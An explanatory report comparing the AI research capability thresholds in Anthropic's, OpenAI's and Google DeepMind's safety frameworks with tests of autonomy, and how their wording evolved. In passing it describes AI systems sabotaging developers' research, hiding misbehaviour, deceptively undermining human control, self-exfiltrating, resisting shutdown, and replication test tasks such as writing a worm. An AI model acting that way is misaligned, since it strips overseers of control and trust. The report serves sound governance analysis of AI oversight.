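# AI research capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, compared with tests of autonomy

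## What is an AI research threshold, and how does it differ from a test of autonomy?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out in advance how capable its models may become before they need stronger safeguards. "Frontier" models are the most capable of the day. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. All three cover dangers such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, as well as a model's ability to do or speed up AI research and development (AI R&D, or ML R&D for "machine learning"). The AI research threshold is the point at which that ability requires stronger safeguards.

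The frameworks began as voluntary documents. In May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. Lawmakers have since built on the frameworks in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance.

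### From a harm to a safeguard

The basic logic runs from a possible harm to a level of capability, then to an evaluation, a determination and a safeguard. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets this out fairly explicitly. Google identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to follow one of them, which it calls a "Critical Capability Level". It tests models against that level with early-warning evaluations, and sets an alert threshold below it because a model may improve between full assessments.

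The developer makes a formal judgement, called a determination, about whether a model has crossed the threshold. A test score alone is not enough, so the developer also weighs expert opinion and other evidence. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer applies safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training) from theft. Others restrict or monitor what people can do with the model and what the model can do on its own.

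OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, based on the risk of severe harm. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, while a Critical model brings a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Critical models need safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

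A recent case from cybersecurity shows the chain in use. In August 2026 OpenAI announced, on the strength of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It ran further evaluations. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gave the determination: given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover security holes that nobody had known about in many well-defended systems, and work out attacks on them, with no human steering it along the way. Astra therefore needed stronger safeguards. (OpenAI was by then rewriting its framework, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported. The OpenAI threshold for AI research described below comes from version 2, of April 2025.)

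The Critical cyber threshold includes autonomy because an attack that needs no skilled person at each step can run in thousands of copies at once. It is much less obvious that autonomy matters in the same way for AI research.

### What AI research consists of

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They design experiments, which includes writing the code and collecting the data. They run the experiments, often across many machines, and watch for failures. Then they analyse the results, which leads to new ideas and restarts the cycle.

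*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives a more detailed list. It divides the work of a leading laboratory into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One group of tasks, for instance, involves monitoring a large training run, spotting problems as they emerge and fixing them. Epoch AI tried to describe separately the tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a promising training recipe, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

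Those choices matter more than the hours they take would suggest, because they set the direction of everything else. AI may also be able to make them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outdid human experts.

AI can do most of the coding without speeding up research a great deal. A model may write in minutes what took an engineer a week, but the experiment may still be delayed until computer chips are free or a person decides whether it is worth running. How much the whole research cycle speeds up depends on the steps that remain slow.

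### Why developers count speed as a risk

Faster research injures nobody by itself, but it could bring other threats sooner. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists automated R&D in the same table as chemical and biological weapons and AI systems that sabotage their developer's work, on the grounds that AI R&D alone could speed up improvements until all those other threats "develop very quickly".

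Suppose a company needs nine months to build and test filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons, and models capable of such help are eighteen months away. The filters would be ready nine months early. If AI research then runs three times as fast and nothing else changes, the dangerous models are only six months away, and the filters will be three months late.

OpenAI similarly reasons that new capabilities and risks could appear too quickly for its current oversight practices to find and reduce them. It counts loss of human control over the AI itself among those risks. Google describes a "cross-cutting risk factor" that could reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) automate AI research and compress many years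 of progress into months.

Chan and colleagues add that automated research could improve capabilities faster than safeguards, because a model's safety is harder to measure than its capability, partly because the model may hide its misbehaviour. Faster research also would not shorten the time workers need to retrain, or the time governments need to understand a technology before they regulate it. The same paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the research process needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers could widen this gap simply by producing more code, experiments and decisions per hour than people can review.

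Automating AI research could also free researchers to spend more time on oversight, and AI agents leave logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's. Better defences, and AI's benefits generally, would come sooner too. A shortage of chips or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work may limit the acceleration. Chan and colleagues do not decide whether it would be good or bad overall, and they describe the evidence for a runaway feedback loop as limited. Justifying a threshold requires only a serious chance that safeguards will fall behind, even if the overall effect remains uncertain.

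Most of this reasoning concerns pace. The filters in the example come too late whether AI agents or people chose the experiments. Some of the reasoning concerns autonomy, because an AI system has more opportunity to sabotage research that nobody checks, and people who have stopped following the work are badly placed to correct it. A developer might therefore want to measure both pace and autonomy, since one can change without the other changing.

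### The autonomy test and the three criteria

An autonomy test measures how much of the research process runs without human direction or approval. Epoch AI's scale, which can serve as such a test, rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The main difference between levels 4 and 5 is therefore whether a person supervises the work.

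Some proposals would prohibit AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. For example, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a forum of AI scientists, agreed at a 2024 meeting in Beijing that an AI system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Such a rule is simple to state, and it addresses the fear that people will no longer have any part in the process.

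The AI research thresholds in the three frameworks use other yardsticks, alone or in combination. They fall into three types.

A developer meets the **assistance criterion** when its model helps every researcher as much as a skilled human assistant would. OpenAI's High level is of this type, with a "mid-career research engineer" as the assistant. For example, a researcher might describe an experiment in the morning and have the working code, results and charts by evening, as she would if a good engineer worked only for her. She still chooses the experiment, and the criterion doesn't require the model to do so.

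A developer meets the **substitution criterion** when models could replace its researchers at a comparable cost. Google's higher level for AI research is of this type. The criterion would apply to a team of twenty, for example, if the company could move them all to other work, hand their projects to AI and get the same research for about the same money. This type of criterion comes closest to an autonomy test, but the two can still differ. Substitution depends on what the models *could* do, while an autonomy test of the kind described here depends on how the laboratory actually works. A company might keep people in charge even if the models could work without them.

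A developer meets the **acceleration criterion** when AI progress runs faster than a stated baseline, however the work is divided. For example, improvements that used to take a year might now take six months. Google's lower level and one of the two routes to Anthropic's threshold use this criterion. Progress can also speed up because a company hires more people or buys more chips, so the developer has to work out how much of the change comes from AI, usually by estimating it.

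A laboratory can meet one criterion without meeting another. For example, every researcher might have a first-rate AI assistant while overall progress barely changes, because everyone is waiting for the same chips. Autonomy and faster progress can also occur separately. In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a project in which agents automatically run research on training a small language model with a single chip. The project is highly autonomous, whether or not it speeds up AI progress as a whole.

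### An imaginary laboratory

The reverse case is harder. In a hypothetical laboratory, 100 researchers set the goals for several thousand AI agents. The agents search the literature, propose experiments, write the code, run the experiments and draft the analysis. A person approves every experiment before it starts, and people decide which results to build into the next model. Progress is much faster than it was before the laboratory used agents, mainly because of their work.

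This is human-directed acceleration, in which AI tools speed up AI progress while people still choose the goals and approve the main steps. The laboratory passes an autonomy test. It would rate no higher than 4 on Epoch AI's scale, because a person approves the outputs, and it has the human approval and assistance that the Beijing statement requires. If a person approved each experiment both before and after the acceleration, the test result would be the same, however much faster new capabilities are arriving.

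Parts of this picture already exist. Anthropic reported that, on Epoch AI's scale, its Claude models "led" 26% of its R&D work in August 2026 and at least collaborated in more than 90% of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites those figures. It also cites Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, on the stage of AI adoption the company was pushing towards in July. At that stage, hundreds to thousands of agents run at once, and people state what they want and step in only for exceptions. That is looser supervision than in the imaginary laboratory, where nothing starts without approval.

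The speed also has some basis in evidence. METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, METR's central estimate was that improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as the company's earlier pace. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, mainly to AI that helps researchers rather than AI that works autonomously. The estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws the same distinction. Anthropic speeds up its work by delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but it does not yet have a system that can design and build its own successor without people.

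The imaginary laboratory could pass even an autonomy test that required its 100 researchers to understand each experiment they approve. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval without understanding is meaningless, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors question researchers about their own projects and stop the work if nobody can explain it. Plenty of laboratories with a human signature on every experiment might fail a test with that requirement. But even if the imaginary laboratory passed, its progress would still be much faster than before, and outsiders, regulators and the company's own safety staff would have correspondingly less time to prepare for what comes next.

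Should a developer treat this laboratory as having crossed an AI research threshold, even though people direct all of its work? Would it cross the thresholds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written?

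## Why did developers separate AI research capability from autonomy?

In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI worried about models that could act on their own. Speeding up AI research was one of the things such a model might do, and neither company gave it a separate threshold. By April 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one. The reasons they gave for the change help show whether they were considering a laboratory like the imaginary one, where progress is fast even though people direct all the work.

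### Replication as the first trigger

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2, and either of two capabilities would move a model to ASL-3. One was the ability to give substantial help with catastrophic misuse, such as building a biological weapon. The other was "autonomous replication in the lab", meaning early signs that a model could gather money and computing power, run copies of itself and avoid shutdown.

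Anthropic planned to test for replication with practical tasks that would each take a specialist two to eight hours, and listed five as placeholders. In one, the model had to write a worm that would spread a working AI agent across a small network of badly protected computers. In another, it had to set up a fake copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelt web address and collect the access keys of customers who mistyped. A third was an ordinary programming job, adding a feature to web software. The model would get ten tries at each task, with a budget of roughly $1,000 a try and no clarification of the instructions. It would pass a task by succeeding once, and cross the threshold by passing half the tasks.

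Anthropic deliberately set its autonomy threshold low to give early warning. It wrote that a model at this level would be unlikely to survive in the real world or get past even simple security. It was more worried that somebody might steal the model. The test was therefore only loosely connected to actual harm, and *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the policy research institute IAPS, describes the pass mark as "difficult to quantify in terms of societal risk".

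AI research came up only in Anthropic's early guess at what ASL-4 might involve. The heading was "Autonomous AI research", but the definition covered any model whose weights would be a "massive boost to a malicious AI development program", whether or not the model was autonomous. People running such a programme could get that boost from a tool they direct. So Anthropic's first published sketch of its AI research threshold already included human-directed acceleration, though Anthropic had in mind people who stole the weights, not its own staff.

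### OpenAI's single category

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. It tracked four kinds of risk, and one of them, "model autonomy", covered both replication and AI research. The framework described autonomy as "a prerequisite for self-exfiltration, self-improvement, and resource acquisition". (Self-exfiltration is a model's escape with its own weights.) If that is right, AI research doesn't need a separate threshold, because a model has to become autonomous before it can improve itself. OpenAI also said it grouped risks together to keep the list fairly short.

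A model would reach OpenAI's Critical level of autonomy if it could survive and replicate "in the wild" with minimal instruction, escape despite the security measures of the time, or conduct AI research "fully autonomously". OpenAI's example of the last was a model that finds and confirms, by itself, a way to double compute efficiency. OpenAI feared that such a model could start an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one.

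The High level, just below Critical, had a lower requirement: the model had to be able to carry out open-ended machine-learning tasks in OpenAI's real code, of a kind that would be a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI mentioned "an immediate speedup for AI research" when explaining this level, so it was considering speed from the beginning. But it defined the level by what the model could do in the code, and did not specify how much faster its researchers had to become.

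The imaginary laboratory would probably have crossed the High level, because its agents write and run experiments. It would not have met the Critical clause on research unless the agents could also have worked without the people, no matter how fast it progressed.

### Google DeepMind starts with two domains

Google DeepMind listed autonomy and machine learning R&D as separate domains in the first version of its framework, in May 2024. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. It would reach the first research level if it "could significantly accelerate AI research at a cutting-edge lab if deployed widely". Google's example was a tripling in the pace of algorithmic progress, which means finding ways to get more out of the same computation. A model would reach the second research level if it could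 fully automate the AI R&D process "at a fraction of human labor costs".

This was the first acceleration criterion in any of the three companies' frameworks. The imaginary laboratory could have met it, because a model "deployed widely" among researchers may triple their progress while they still choose every experiment. Google reserved full automation for the higher level, so it evidently saw that AI could greatly speed up research before taking over the whole process.

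Google's stated reason for the AI research level was misuse. A company that mismanaged such a model might let it reach malicious actors, who could then build advanced AI of their own. Google gave a similar reason for the autonomy level, saying that bad actors might support a model that copied itself and that such a model would be hard to contain. Its explanations barely addressed the danger that a well-run laboratory might move too fast for its own safeguards.

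### Anthropic demotes replication

In October 2024 Anthropic changed replication from a trigger for ASL-3 safeguards into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations, but the safeguards would no longer be required automatically. Anthropic said it had picked replication in 2023 to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now believed the abilities it had originally described "would not necessitate the ASL-3 standard". That fits its 2023 remark that such a model would probably not last long in the outside world.

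In the same version Anthropic added a threshold called "Autonomous AI Research and Development". A model could cross it in either of two ways:

- It could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works only remotely. This is a substitution criterion.
- It could "cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". This is an acceleration criterion.

Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of the algorithms. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of leading models grew about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. The estimate multiplies a 4.2-fold annual increase in computation by 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. Acceleration would count as dramatic if two years of this growth happened in one, an increase of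 35 × 35, or about 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the new threshold. One was the familiar worry that progress would outrun its ability to deal with the risks. The other was that models which significantly advance AI development might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields. Anthropic proposed to measure the effective compute of the world's most capable model, regardless of how its developers had divided the work between people and AI or who had directed it.

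Anthropic nevertheless kept an autonomy test as a preliminary check. It would consider both routes ruled out if a model could not yet perform, by itself, a wide range of software tasks of two to eight hours. This assumes that a model too weak for half a day's independent work cannot speed up research dramatically. The assumption was probably safe in 2024, given that the bar was a doubling of the whole field's pace, but it could be wrong. A company might get large gains from a tool that works in ten-minute bursts with a person checking each result, and Anthropic's procedure would have ruled out dramatic acceleration without measuring those gains. Anthropic promised to test for the full threshold once a model could perform the two-to-eight-hour tasks.

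In March 2025 Anthropic divided the threshold in two so that it could attach different safeguards to each part. Automating the entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, and dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5. Anthropic had already warned in the 2024 version that dramatic acceleration in particular would probably require more security than ASL-3. Under the new version, a model at AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security, which is meant to stop most attackers but not states that target the company specifically. Anthropic also had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. A model at AI R&D-5 needed at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states from stealing the weights, and Anthropic expected to write a similar case for it.

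Anthropic numbered the thresholds as if models would replace junior researchers first and accelerate the field afterwards. The order could be reversed if people used very good tools to double the pace of progress while the company still needed its junior staff. The definition of AI R&D-5 allowed a model to reach that threshold first, and Anthropic itself remarked that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) describes the split as a clarification of which thresholds need more than ASL-3 safeguards. It did not change either threshold in the next version of its framework, in May 2025, and redefined acceleration only in 2026.

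### OpenAI breaks up "model autonomy"

OpenAI made its own split two weeks after Anthropic's. In April 2025 OpenAI divided model autonomy into three. AI self-improvement became a "Tracked Category", with capability levels and required safeguards. Two other capabilities became "Research Categories", which OpenAI would study without setting such levels:

- **Long-range autonomy** is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, with no person directing it.
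- **Autonomous replication and adaptation** is the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and pay for its own operations, while committing crimes that together cause severe harm.

To be tracked, a risk had to meet five conditions. It had to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", which means that nobody could have caused the same harm with the tools of 2021. The harm also had to be immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI argued that self-improvement deserved separate treatment because it could lead to a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", and because it needed different evaluations from the other two. As for those, their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". (A threat model is an account of who or what would cause the harm, and by what steps.)

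Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that AI research capability and autonomy were distinct threats, but strongly disliked the demotion of autonomy. He argued that autonomy was emerging rapidly and that results from RepliBench, a new benchmark, showed models were already close to replicating by themselves. He wanted OpenAI to keep tracking both capabilities at the top level.

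He has a good case on measurement. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company's tracked categories had "mature evaluations". Yet Anthropic had already written replication tasks with a pass mark in 2023. For its new High level, OpenAI chose to compare a model with giving every researcher in the company a good engineer, and it is harder to write a task that tests this.

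OpenAI's objection to replication mainly concerned the threat model, though, and a good test would not resolve that objection. A model may copy itself in a test without anyone being able to explain how it would go on to kill thousands of people. OpenAI still took some account of autonomy. If a model combined long-range autonomy with a High or Critical capability in a tracked category, OpenAI planned to require a report on safeguards against misalignment.

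OpenAI's reasons do not explain another change to the High level. In 2023, that level depended on whether a model could complete certain research tasks. In 2025, it depended on how much the model helped researchers. This introduced the assistance criterion, which includes work that people direct. OpenAI changed the Critical level less. It still described that level as "fully automated AI R&D", but now accepted a large, sustained increase in speed as one sign of it.

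### The autonomy level that Google dropped

By September 2025 Google had three sets of capability levels, for misuse, machine learning R&D and misalignment, and had dropped its 2024 autonomy domain. It most likely did so in February 2025 with version 2.0 of its framework, which it built around misuse and "deceptive alignment" (Google DeepMind, 2025).

Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) announced that version and listed three main changes: recommended security for each capability level, a more rigorous procedure before release, and an approach to deceptive alignment. It did not mention dropping the autonomy level, so any explanation of why the company dropped it is partly a guess.

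The best guess is that deceptive alignment replaced autonomy. Google defined deceptive alignment as the risk of "an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control", and proposed to detect when models gained the reasoning ability they would need to do this. In 2024 it had imagined criminals using a model that copies itself. Now it also worried about a model working against its own developer. On this reading, Google still cared about autonomy but now treated it as a misalignment risk rather than a misuse risk.

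Google said more about AI research. It recommended particularly strong security for models that could "significantly accelerate and/or automate AI development", because their uncontrolled spread could make it much harder for society to adapt to the pace of progress. The "and/or" includes models that accelerate research without automating it, and the concern about pace would apply to them too.

### Was human-directed acceleration a motive?

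None of the three developers gave it as a reason for the separation.

The frameworks' wording shows that developers at least distinguished faster research from automated research. Google put them on separate levels in 2024, and Anthropic joined them with an "or" a few months later. The separate criterion would have been pointless if either company had thought that acceleration required full automation. But other choices suggest that the developers weren't deliberately trying to cover research that people direct. Anthropic kept the word "Autonomous" in the threshold's name and let an autonomy checkpoint rule out both acceleration and automation, although such a checkpoint is poorly suited to detecting acceleration under human direction.

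More probably, the developers were worried about the pace of AI progress and wrote some of their thresholds in terms of pace. Such a threshold covers human-directed acceleration whether or not its drafters thought of it. But nobody had spelled out how to treat that case, so a developer facing it would have to interpret its own policy. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, would settle any unintended ambiguity.

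## What do the current thresholds say?

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from 15 April 2025, and the company announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Each developer defines its AI research threshold in a few sentences, and a single word, such as "any", "both" or "has", can determine whether a laboratory has crossed it.

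### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic calls its threshold "Automated R&D in key domains", and gives AI, energy, robotics and weapons as examples of those domains. A model meets the threshold if it could "fully automate" or dramatically speed up the work of a large, first-rate research team in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now Anthropic tests only for AI R&D, because models are probably strongest there and their effect is easier to assess. A model that transformed weapons research but did little for AI research would fit the general description without meeting either of the two conditions Anthropic checks.

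The first condition is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. For example, if the research staff cost $1 billion a year, models that did all their work for $5 billion would still meet the condition.

This is a much higher bar than the one in Anthropic's 2025 version, which required replacing an entry-level researcher. A laboratory that could do without its junior staff but still needed its best scientists would have crossed the old threshold but would not meet the new condition. According to Anthropic's change log, the main danger at the entry-level threshold was "autonomous internal sabotage" by AI systems. Version 3.4 has a separate threshold for sabotage, which appears to serve part of the old threshold's purpose. It covers models that people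 rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge.

The second condition is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI R&D. Anthropic will conclude that this has happened only if all of the following are true:

- It observes or expects AI's overall capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. (Anthropic warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.)
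- The new rate is double both the rate that Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations, in the absence of significant help from AI.
- The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

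Two of these choices make the threshold easier to cross. Because Anthropic wrote "observe or expect", it can act on a forecast before progress has doubled. It also requires only that automation be a plausible explanation for much of the doubling, which is a fairly low standard of proof.

Using two baselines makes the threshold harder to cross. Suppose the easy discoveries run out and progress would halve without AI, but AI tools restore it to its old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than it used to be. Anthropic revised the threshold in July partly to settle this case, and under the revision a laboratory in this position has not crossed it. Anthropic argues that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there may be good reason to expect a steady trend rather than an accelerating one.

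That answer fits the concern about pace, because everyone outside the laboratory has as much time to prepare as before. But by then AI would account for half of the laboratory's progress. If somebody found a new and productive line of research, progress would no longer be held back, and the pace could rise quite suddenly with no earlier warning from this threshold.

The last condition in the list may exclude more than Anthropic intended. A laboratory might adopt AI agents and double its pace, then stay at that pace because a chip shortage prevents further gains. On a literal reading, it has not crossed the threshold, since continuing the trend would not bring greater acceleration, even though new capabilities would keep arriving twice as fast as before. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, which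 then helps even more, so the criterion is more a test for a feedback loop that has begun to affect speed than a test of speed itself.

Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had already changed the wording once, in April 2026, five weeks after rewriting the whole policy. It also says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards, but version 3.4 has no such thresholds for AI research.

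### OpenAI's assistant and its fivefold speed-up

OpenAI defines AI self-improvement as an AI system's ability to accelerate AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. A model reaches the High level when its impact is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

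Measuring against a fixed 2024 baseline counts the cumulative gains from successive models. If OpenAI compared each new model only with the one before it, each release might add less help than an engineer would, even after the combined gains had reached that level. But the baseline becomes harder to reconstruct every year, because some researchers joined the company after 2024 and those who were there earlier now work on different problems with different methods.

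OpenAI leaves several of the other words undefined. A "mid-career" engineer could have five years' experience or fifteen. "Every" researcher could mean each one individually, or the research staff on average. A model that greatly helps the people who write training code but does little for those who design new architectures might meet the threshold on the second reading but not the first. "Impact" could mean what the model has already done for researchers or what it would do if they all used it well. The latter is more likely, because OpenAI describes its thresholds in general as things an AI system "might be able to help someone do" or do on its own.

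OpenAI's definition of the High level also doesn't specify how much faster research would go with those assistants. OpenAI presents the level as an early sign that self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate", and says it should have made good progress by then on the safety and security work it will need later. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judges that the High level is "not too high", since models below it are not frightening in this category. That is probably right for an early-warning level, though knowing when a model has reached the level is harder than deciding where to set it.

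A model reaches the Critical level if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI defines this by either of two indicators:

- The leading indicator, which should come first, is a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a model that causes a "generational model improvement" in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of such an improvement is the step from its model o1 to its model o3, compressed to four weeks.

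The leading indicator resembles a substitution criterion but has no condition on cost. An agent that outperformed the best human scientists would qualify even if OpenAI could afford to run it for only an hour a day. OpenAI also doesn't explain what "superhuman" covers. An agent could be better than any person at designing experiments but unable to keep a large training run going through a hardware failure.

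The lagging indicator is an acceleration criterion that would take several months to confirm. At four weeks per generation, at least three generations of models would pass in that time. OpenAI therefore depends on the leading indicator for any useful warning.

The two indicators also don't fit their heading, "fully automated AI R&D", equally well. A superhuman research agent is at least close to that description. A fivefold speed-up might happen while people still chose the goals and approved the experiments, and the lagging indicator has no condition on who makes those decisions. If "defined as" has its usual meaning, a laboratory where people direct everything would reach Critical once it had kept up that pace for long enough. But OpenAI also calls the speed-up an "indicator", which suggests it is evidence of full automation, and a company that knew its people were still in charge could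 argue that the evidence was misleading in its case. The first reading follows the grammar more closely, but OpenAI could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

### Google's "has been used"

Google's lower level, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", applies to a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", with the result that AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google gives no number and has dropped the tripling it offered as an example in 2024, so "substantially" is a matter of judgement.

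The level also now requires that the acceleration has already happened, whereas in 2024 it covered a model that "could" accelerate research if deployed widely. A newly trained model therefore cannot be at this level before it has been used, however capable it is. This fits poorly with Google's description of a Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of capabilities that a model needs to cause severe harm, because a record of past use is not a capability. The difference may be modest in practice, since Google can set an alert threshold a little below the level, and staff may use a model for some time before Google releases it.

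Google also has a good argument for looking at results. When it tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon, it has to allow for outsiders who try harder than its testers did. But it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine learning R&D than it does, so it may use information about its own acceleration as evidence, alongside its tests.

The level doesn't define "AI progress", which could mean Google's progress or the whole field's. Google's plan to use its own record suggests it means Google's. Anthropic's second condition has the same ambiguity, although its 2024 version referred to the world's most capable model. A company that has fallen behind might double its own pace and catch up with its rivals while the world's best models improve no faster than before. It would have crossed a threshold based on its own progress, but not one based on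 the field's.

In explaining its security recommendation for this level, Google says it expects acceleration to come "from systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". Those workflows could well include people. This is the closest any of the three companies comes to describing human-directed acceleration in the text of a threshold.

The higher level, "ML R&D automation level 1", applies to a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" whose job is to improve AI capabilities, at a total cost approximately comparable to the team's. This cost condition is easier to meet than in 2024, when automation had to cost a fraction of what human labour did. It is still stricter than Anthropic's, which allows a factor of five.

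"Any team" can mean whichever team one picks, or at least one team. The difference is large, since a model might replace a small group that tunes data filters long before it could replace the people who plan the next flagship model. Google most likely means whichever team one picks. It justifies very strong security at this level by citing the danger that someone with the model and enough computing power could quickly reach far more powerful capabilities. Replacing one small group would hardly make that possible.

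Google counts only teams that work on capabilities, while Anthropic counts all of its research scientists and engineers, which on a plain reading includes those who work on safety. If models could replace everyone who makes AI more capable but nobody who makes it safer, Google would have reached its higher level. Anthropic would not have met its first condition, even though this is one of the more alarming forms automation could take, so it would have to rely on the second.

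### The clauses side by side

Each clause mainly fits one of the three types of criterion: assistance, substitution or acceleration. The table also separates what a model could do from what has already happened.

| Developer and clause | Type | Ability or result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, general description: can "fully automate" the work of top research teams | Substitution | Ability | No baseline given |
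| Anthropic, general description: can "otherwise dramatically accelerate" that work | Acceleration | Ability | No baseline given |
| Anthropic, first condition: could replace all its research scientists and engineers | Substitution | Ability | Cost of the staff, within a factor of five |
| Anthropic, second condition: double the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | Acceleration | Result, observed or expected | Both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate, without significant AI help |
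| OpenAI, High: a good engineer as assistant for every researcher | Assistance | Unclear ("impact") | The same researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI, Critical, heading: "fully automated AI R&D" | Substitution | Ability | No baseline given |
| OpenAI, Critical, leading indicator: superhuman research-scientist agent | Substitution | Ability | Human scientists, with no condition on cost |
| OpenAI, Critical, lagging indicator: a model generation in one fifth of the time, for several months | Acceleration | Result, observed | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
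| Google, acceleration level 1: use of the model has substantially accelerated AI progress | Acceleration | Result, observed | Historical rates |
| Google, automation level 1: can do the work of any team improving AI | Substitution | Ability | Cost of the team, approximately equal |

All three companies have at least one substitution clause and one acceleration clause, but only OpenAI has an assistance clause. Anthropic joins substitution and acceleration with an "or", so either one meets the threshold, and OpenAI does the same at its Critical level. Google treats them separately and recommends less security for acceleration than for substitution.

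The general description in Anthropic's policy doesn't exactly match its two conditions. A model that dramatically accelerated a research team's work would fit the description even if a lack of chips kept the field's progress almost unchanged, but the second condition requires progress itself to double. Since Anthropic says it will consider the threshold met if either condition holds, the conditions are the better guide to what it will do.

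### What "fully" leaves open

The thresholds still require autonomy mostly through the word "fully". Anthropic writes "fully substitute", OpenAI "fully automated" and Google "fully automate", but none of them defines the word. Suppose a model does 95% of a team's work, and one person stays on to catch its rare but serious mistakes. On a strict reading, the model has not fully automated the work, even if the team now produces ten times as much. On a looser reading, the remaining 5% is too small to matter. The cost conditions give the looser reading some support, because a company could count that person's salary as part of the cost of using AI, as it would count the wages of a technician who maintains a machine.

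Even on the strict reading, "fully" allows for people to keep directing the work. If models replaced every research scientist and engineer at Anthropic, the company would meet the first condition, but its executives could still set the goals, decide how many chips each project received and approve every large training run. Anyone testing for human approval would still find it at the top of the company, though no longer in the research teams.

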